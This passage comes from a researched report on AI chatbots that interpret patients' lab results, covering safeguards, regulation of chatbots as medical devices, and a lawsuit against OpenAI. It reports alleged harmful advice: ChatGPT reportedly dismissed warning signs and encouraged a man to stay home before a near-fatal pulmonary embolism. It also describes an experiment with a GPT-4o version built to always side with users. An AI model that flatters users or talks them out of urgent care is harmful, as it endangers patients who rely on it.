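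The best design is also unsettled. An earlier review, *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results*, favours horizontal bars with coloured blocks. But in Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues' experiment, the colour gradient helped people tell mild results from serious ones better than blocks did. Lustria and colleagues describe another experiment in which people found colour-coded blocks more discouraging than simpler displays.

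The largest test with real patients found almost no effect on how often they sent messages. In August 2024, Vanderbilt University Medical Center added plain-language explanations and a graphic to common lab results, with a note that the clinical team would contact patients about anything concerning. *Patient-Friendly Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging Among Adult Outpatients* (Steitz, Guide and colleagues, 2025) covers 829,902 results that patients viewed in 2024. Patients sent a message within a day of 17.5% of results before the change and 17.3% after it. For tests ordered in primary care, the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The explanations may still have helped patients understand their results, but the study did not measure this.

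A chatbot could put the extra mark into words by saying that a value is slightly high but well below the level that usually worries doctors. Clinicians should supply that level. Older OpenAI models gave varying reference ranges when Meyer, Schömig and Streichert repeated the same request, and a model might be just as inconsistent about thresholds for concern.

### Assistants inside the portal

An assistant inside the portal can read results directly, so nobody has to photograph a report or copy the values. It may also have access to earlier results and medicines. In the ChatGPT Health test, adding data greatly reduced over-triage of patients who could stay at home, but it did not reduce under-triage of emergencies.

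*Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* describes a trial of an assistant based on GPT-4.1 at UC San Diego Health in July and August 2025. The 131 participants used a test copy of the portal to ask about their own results, and they gave the assistant a usability score of 81 out of 100. The researchers checked some answers at first but did not log them or review them systematically for errors, so the score is not evidence of accuracy or safety.

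The sample also favoured the assistant. Participants were volunteers, 82% had a college degree, and they could choose any result in their record, including old ones that a doctor had presumably already explained.

A satisfied user may still be poorly informed. In one example from the paper, a patient with several colon polyps asked how worried to be. According to the paper, the benign tissue in one polyp was reassuring, but its size still called for continued monitoring, and the patient would have benefited from knowing which questions to ask.

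The developers had instructed the model to use only the test results provided and never to invent any. This should reduce made-up findings, but a model that followed it strictly would also ignore the patient's medicines, and access to those is one of the main reasons to put an assistant inside the record. Epic, which makes the portal software and employs some of the paper's authors, has since begun testing the assistant with thousands of simulated patients and an AI grader that human reviewers periodically audit. These tests may overstate how well the assistant works for real patients, because simulated patients in the Oxford trial did much better with chatbots than real people did.

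### Questions to take to the clinician

A chatbot can also suggest questions for patients to ask and leave the answers to the clinician. He, Bhasuran and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data*, cite earlier research in which written question lists improved communication and patients' recall. They used GPT-4o and a small Llama 3.2 model to write questions from the lab results, diagnoses and medicines of nine older patients. For example, for a man with triglycerides of 329 milligrams per decilitre, GPT-4o suggested asking how urgently he needed to lower them and what steps to take.

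Three family physicians rated the questions over three rounds, and the team revised the instructions after each of the first two. In the first round, the physicians considered 90.5% of the questions medically valid, but a few contained errors, such as a false link between insulin and a thyroid hormone. By the last round, two physicians accepted at least 97% of GPT-4o's questions and the third accepted 74%. The three also agreed poorly on the questions' importance.

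The team then chose 30 of the better questions and showed ten to each of 134 adults with chronic conditions. On average, they found 25 of the 30 reasonably easy to understand and 19 reasonably useful. They judged the questions for an imaginary patient, and nobody took the questions to an appointment, so the study does not show whether the questions improve care.

A poor question does less harm than a wrong answer if the patient soon sees someone who can correct it. A list of questions doesn't help a person who needs care tonight or has no appointment, so a chatbot should establish how urgent the case is before offering one. In the later rounds, the models wrote 20 questions per patient, which is too many for a 15-minute visit. He and colleagues suggest using the top five to ten.

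### Drafts that a clinician reviews

With a drafting assistant like Stanford's, a physician who knows the patient can correct an explanation before it does harm. KFF Health News reports the launch of Stanford's tool but no results from it.

Some evidence comes from similar drafts written to answer patients' messages. In studies described by He and colleagues, GPT-4's drafts scored higher than physicians' own replies for empathy and about the same for accuracy. They also mention PAM Chat, a system whose 20,000 or more replies went through nurses and which was associated with faster responses and higher patient satisfaction. Neither finding shows how often reviewers catch mistakes, which matters most for safety.

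In a Colorado study, researchers had ChatGPT summarise 30 radiology reports and asked four patients to rate the summaries. According to KFF Health News, 108 of 118 responses indicated that a summary had clarified the report, but some summaries gave findings too much or too little weight. A reviewing clinician would have to catch these errors, but a busy one could easily overlook them in a well-written draft.

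Reviewed drafts also tend to arrive late. Of the results that patients viewed at Vanderbilt in 2024, they saw 69.4% before their clinician did. Many patients will have asked a chatbot before the approved explanation reaches them. Hospitals could at least show whether a clinician has looked at a result. Patients in the studies that Lustria and colleagues reviewed wanted a sign of this, such as a check mark, and often contacted the clinic just to find out.

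### Disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models stated that they were not qualified to give medical advice. Between February and April 2025, they put 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 onwards. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model, included such a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers, while the 2025 models did so in 0.97%. For questions about test results, the rate fell from 9.6% to zero. The decline was uneven, since Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, included a disclaimer in 99% of its answers about test results.

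Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so their findings are compatible with those of Reis and colleagues, whose models nearly always gave that advice. Newer models appear to seldom include disclaimers about their limits but still advise people to see a clinician.

Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer, but there is little evidence that this would protect anyone. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A stronger banner, warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, slightly reduced their trust but left them about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing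 to make amends. People may be more open to a warning about a blood test than about a quarrel, so the finding may not fully apply to lab results.

The evidence from studies of medical advice is weaker but also discouraging. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), disclaimers did little to reduce trust, and their position on the page made no significant difference. In August 2025, Denecke and Gabarron showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot answers for *But it sounded confident* (2026). Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants would seek a second opinion, and 35.7% of participants accepted an answer about a headache with disturbed vision that the researchers considered wrong. The study did not vary disclaimers independently of accuracy and tone, so it cannot isolate the effect of disclaimers.

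Stronger instructions may not help much either. *Interacting with fallible AI* describes four experiments, on tasks unrelated to health, in which researchers told some people to be sceptical and check every piece of AI advice. Only one experiment found a benefit. A warning about a specific gap might work better, such as a note that the chatbot does not know which medicines the patient takes and that some medicines can raise potassium. That would give the patient something to do, but it is untested.

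### Teaching patients

In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested short lessons about the risks of asking ChatGPT health questions. In late 2024 they randomly assigned Australian adults without a university degree to an animation, a set of images or no lesson, and analysed 592 responses. Participants rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

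| Question for ChatGPT | Animation | Images | No lesson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does this blood test measure? | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| What does my blood test result mean? | 2.62 | 2.80 | 3.26 |

The lessons made people more wary of asking a chatbot for an interpretation but didn't discourage general questions. However, the trial measured intentions, and people may behave differently when they see a flagged result on a Friday night. The trial also treated avoidance as the goal, based on what ChatGPT could do in early 2024. Avoiding a chatbot is only safer if the patient has somewhere better to ask. Since many people already use chatbots to understand lab results, it may be more useful to teach them to include the reference range, their medicines and earlier results.

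In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the questions people ask chatbots. They randomly assigned 300 people in the UK to ChatGPT, Gemini or Le Chat, with or without a tip to ask about the possible consequences of each medical option. Participants then looked for information about breast or prostate cancer screening, and their typical prompt was seven words long.

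Without the tip, the answers earned about 17% of the available points on one scale for evidence-based health information and 13% on another. The tip improved the scores but explained only about 5% and 4% of their variation. Even when the researchers wrote detailed prompts themselves, ChatGPT and Gemini earned less than half of the points. Participants' scores were low partly because they asked about screening in general, while many of the points concerned a particular test. The trial did not test whether people understood the answers or made better decisions.

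### Delaying sensitive results

A hospital can hold back a sensitive result, such as a biopsy report, for a few days so that a clinician can call first. The main argument for the delay is that, without it, some patients get frightening news with nobody to explain it. Lustria and colleagues describe a woman who saw an abnormal result on a weekend and thought she had cancer until her doctor reassured her on the next working day. In interviews, parents of children with cancer preferred to hear about abnormal results from the child's doctor. A delay might also reduce the number of people who turn to a chatbot because they cannot yet talk to a clinician.

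Many patients would object to a delay, since most want their results immediately. In a survey of 8,139 American portal users and caregivers, many said that seeing results directly made them less worried than waiting. Early access also helps patients prepare for appointments and notice errors. A delay is useful only if the clinician calls before it ends, because otherwise the patient waits longer for the same unexplained result.

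Letting patients choose avoids some of this conflict. When a Dutch portal offered this choice, most users set a one-day delay for lab results, though some later shortened it. None of the 39 studies in the review randomly assigned patients to immediate or delayed release, so the evidence is more about what patients prefer than about what is good for them.

### Ranking the safeguards

The table ranks safeguards by the strength of the evidence on them, whether or not that evidence shows a benefit. Disclaimers rank high because a large experiment tested them, even though it found little benefit. Critical-value rules come last because nobody seems to have tested them in a chatbot. A company could still sensibly adopt them early, since they are cheap and address errors that can kill.

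| Safeguard | Best evidence | Tested effect | Plausible but untested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required questions | Randomized study of chatbot users with real symptoms | More accurate lists of diagnoses | Better advice about lab results |
| Number lines and "not concerned until here" marks | Randomized survey with imaginary results | Less alarm about some mild abnormalities | Fewer unnecessary visits |
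| Disclaimers | Randomized experiment on personal conflicts | Slightly less trust, no clear change in decisions | Safer health decisions if the warning is specific |
| Short lessons | Randomized trial | Less intention to ask for an interpretation | Safer use of chatbots |
| Prompting tips | Randomized trial on cancer screening | Somewhat better answers | Better decisions |
| Red-flag rules | Vignette audits of symptom checkers | Many emergencies caught, with over-triage | Fewer emergencies missed by chatbots |
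| Clinician-reviewed drafts | Ratings of drafts and hospital use | More empathetic drafts | Fewer errors reaching patients |
| Question lists | Ratings by three physicians and 134 patients | Mostly clear questions | More useful appointments |
| Portal assistants | Survey of 131 volunteers | High usability ratings | Accurate and safe explanations |
| Delayed release | Surveys and interviews | None | Less distress if a clinician calls in time |
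| Critical-value rules in a chatbot | Laboratory practice only | None | Faster care for dangerous results |

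## How regulators treat symptom checkers and chatbots

Most of these safeguards are voluntary unless a regulator requires them. Regulators can demand evidence of safety if a symptom checker or chatbot is a medical device. Whether it is one depends mainly on the purpose its maker states. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, software is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose disease or guide treatment, but not if it only offers general health information.

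### The maker's stated purpose

Suppose a patient asks about a thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) result of 6.0, where the lab's upper limit is 4.0. Any of four products could answer that a slightly high TSH can be an early sign of an underactive thyroid but often returns to normal, so doctors usually repeat the test after two or three months.

| Product | Stated purpose | Likely status |
| --- | --- | --- |
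| Reference website | General education | Not a device |
| General chatbot | Answering questions on any subject | Usually not a device |
| App for patients | Interpreting their results and advising them what to do | Device |
| Tool for doctors | Suggesting diagnoses for a doctor to check | Device in the EU and UK, often exempt in the US |

A patient who relies on a wrong answer faces much the same risk whichever product gave it. The test also lets companies reduce their legal duties by choosing their words carefully. But a disclaimer is not decisive, because regulators can also consider a product's advertising and design.

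### The United States

The 21st Century Cures Act, which also led to the immediate release of test results, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from device law. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reissued on January 29, explains the four conditions for this exemption. Software must meet all of them:

- It does not analyse medical images or raw signals from lab tests or monitors.
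- It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can check the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software.

A potassium result in a patient's record counts as medical information, so a chatbot that explains it could meet the first two conditions, but it fails the third if it advises patients. The FDA says that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, and it lists software that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes as an example. The exemption relies on a professional noticing when a recommendation is poorly supported, and Shekar and colleagues' experiments suggest that patients often can't do this.

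The 2026 guidance is more lenient towards tools for doctors. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules when such a tool offers only one recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. For example, software may suggest a single diagnosis to a doctor from symptoms, vital signs and lab values if the alternatives are highly unlikely. This policy does not cover products that give the same diagnosis directly to patients.

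Regulators also consider urgency. Software that uses heart enzyme results to identify a possible heart attack remains a device even if only doctors use it, because they may not have time to check its reasoning. A chatbot that recognises emergencies in lab results is safer for patients, but a company that advertises this ability will find it harder to argue that its product only provides information.

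The FDA also revised its policy on general wellness products on January 6. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that software is not a device if its only purpose is to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. A chatbot that suggests a regular bedtime could qualify for this exclusion, but one that explains a high TSH probably would not, because the explanation concerns a possible thyroid disease.

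The FDA lists types of lower-risk software for which it does not enforce its device rules. The list includes programs that use a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to consult a professional, and questionnaires that recommend a type of health care facility. These descriptions fit most symptom checkers. They fit chatbots less well, because chatbots hold open-ended conversations and may interpret lab results, but the FDA does not present the list as complete.

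In January, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the agency would not go after something "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google", though it would guard against major safety concerns, MeriTalk reported. His remarks were not formal policy, and he had left the agency by July. That month, the acting commissioner disowned some policies that Makary had announced in medical journals (Al-Faruque (2026), in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*), but those concerned drug and cell therapies, not chatbots.

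In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and asked for views on how to assess their risk, test them before release and monitor them afterwards. The proposed framework would consider how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). By that standard, telling a patient to ignore a potassium level of 6.8 is much riskier than explaining what potassium is. Patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). But the discussion paper creates no new duties, and it concerns products that are already devices, so it may not apply to a general chatbot.

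### The European Union

Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least risk class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Before software in any of these classes can be sold, an independent certifier called a notified body must assess the product or its maker's quality system. Software that works mainly with lab values may instead fall under a separate regulation for laboratory diagnostics, which has its own risk classes.

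Unlike American law, the EU rules have no general exemption for tools that advise doctors. But the maker's intended purpose still decides whether software is a medical device, and the regulation's definition of that purpose covers what the maker says in promotional material as well as in instructions.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. Its maker must then also manage the quality of its data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply to devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest.

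A general chatbot with no medical purpose is not high-risk on these grounds. The Act still has rules for general-purpose models and requires companies to make clear that users are talking to AI, but complying with these rules does not show whether the chatbot explains a TSH result correctly.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain's device rules still derive from older EU directives, under which the maker of a symptom checker could often place it in class I, the lowest-risk class, and certify it without an outside assessment. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has long planned to move riskier software into higher classes.

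In a 2023 blog post, the MHRA applied the intended-purpose test to large language models. It said that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model that a developer adapts or directs towards medical purposes probably is one. A company that builds a blood test app on a general-purpose model may therefore have duties that the model's developer does not.

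The MHRA also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies to find out how to test AI devices. In September 2025, it launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare, with recommendations planned for 2026. Device law does not easily cover some of the products that worry patient groups, such as Google's AI Overviews, because their makers present them as general search tools. The standards that Liver UK and other charities requested in November could cover such products even if they are not classed as devices.

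### What device status has required of symptom checkers

In the United States, the FDA has let companies sell typical symptom checkers without first submitting evidence. Makers of class I devices in Europe had more duties. They had to evaluate the clinical evidence, register the product, monitor it after release and report serious incidents, but no outside body checked the evidence before sale.

These duties did not prevent the weaknesses that audits found. Babylon's symptom checker was a self-certified class I device while researchers were disputing the company's claims about its accuracy. TechCrunch reported in 2021 that the MHRA had written to a doctor that it shared his safety concerns about Babylon. This shows the limits of self-certification more than of device law, since Rule 11 now requires an outside assessment for most such software. The audits did not compare tools that had passed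 such an assessment with tools that had not, so they cannot show how much it helps.

Incident reports supplied the cases for the 2025 symptom checker study based on real triage errors. Reports of chatbot errors could similarly supply realistic lab-result vignettes, but device law does not require a company to report its chatbot's errors if the chatbot is not a device.

### The terms and reach of ChatGPT's health features

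OpenAI presents its health features as a supplement to medical care. It states in its help page *Health in ChatGPT*, as of December 1, 2026, that Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". On the same page, it invites users to select a lab result to learn what it means and how their results have changed, without typing a question. Under the intended-purpose test, the disclaimer suggests that Health provides general information, but the lab-result feature looks more like the patient app in the table. No regulator appears to have ruled on whether the disclaimer or the feature matters more.

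The July release was limited to adults, but the help page now describes parental controls for linked teenage accounts. OpenAI does not use synced records to target adverts, but it may use conversations that refer to those records to improve its models unless users opt out.

OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK from the January launch of ChatGPT Health. Axios reported that local regulations there required additional compliance measures, which could refer to privacy law, device law or both. The three regions were still excluded when the wider release began in July, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT now reads health data, just not in Germany* (2026). On December 1, Health was available only in the United States.

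Withholding ChatGPT Health from Europe keeps people's medical records out of the product, but people there can still paste lab results into ordinary ChatGPT and get an interpretation, perhaps a less informed one.

### The pulmonary embolism lawsuit

On July 22, 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports his claim that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) nearly killed him. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

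Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT told him in June 2025, after he had several dizzy spells, that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. The chatbot allegedly encouraged him to recover at home in a recliner and supported his decision not to go to hospital. On July 13, he was taken to intensive care with clots in both lungs, hours after the chatbot had allegedly dismissed tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous". His doctors reportedly thought his immobility had probably caused the clots.

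The complaint also says that in February 2025 Winters asked ChatGPT whether his level of PSA, a protein that doctors measure to check the prostate, fitted his diagnosis of chronic prostatitis. ChatGPT allegedly replied that such levels were not typical of the condition, but did not tell him to see a doctor about them.

These allegations are unproven, and the plaintiff's lawyers chose which conversations to quote. Some details also make the cause harder to establish. An emergency crew examined Winters after he fell ill during a sermon on June 8 and considered him stable. His doctors later thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. If so, the first clots may have formed before his weeks in the recliner, which would weaken the claim that ChatGPT's advice caused them but strengthen the claim that it missed warning signs.

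The case concerns GPT-4o, not ChatGPT Health. The complaint cites Mount Sinai's figure for missed emergencies, but that figure came from testing a different model on two scenarios. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes the suit as reportedly the first over harmful medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot. However, the family of a man who died of an overdose had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's advice about drugs.

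### Should chatbots be regulated as devices?

Supporters of device rules want companies to show that their products are safe before patients rely on them. Martin (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argues that the FDA should act against ChatGPT Health because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral. Winters' lawyers also want testing before release, similar to that for medical devices. Provider groups have told the FDA that developers should be responsible for the safety of generative AI devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The case for device rules is stronger for a feature that explains a patient's own lab results than for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

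Opponents worry about losing cheap and convenient help. Makary told Healthcare Brew (2026) in March that society had accepted the risk of occasional wrong medical information from Google or ChatGPT. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, points to an AI service that renews prescriptions for $4 as an example of what light regulation allows. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents AI developers among other businesses, warns that poorly designed rules could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. These concerns are reasonable, but low prices and easy access do little for a patient whose chatbot misses an emergency.

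Rules may also lag behind the products. ChatGPT's health section ran on GPT-5 mini in January 2026 and on newer models by July, so an approval of the January version would soon have been out of date. The FDA partly addresses this problem for AI devices by approving a plan for future changes in advance. The maker describes the updates it expects and the tests each must pass. For a chatbot, those tests could include a fixed set of unpublished lab-result vignettes, and regulators could add the access for outside auditors that Pu and colleagues want. Such a plan suits small adjustments better than replacing an entire model, which may change the chatbot's advice in ways nobody listed beforehand.
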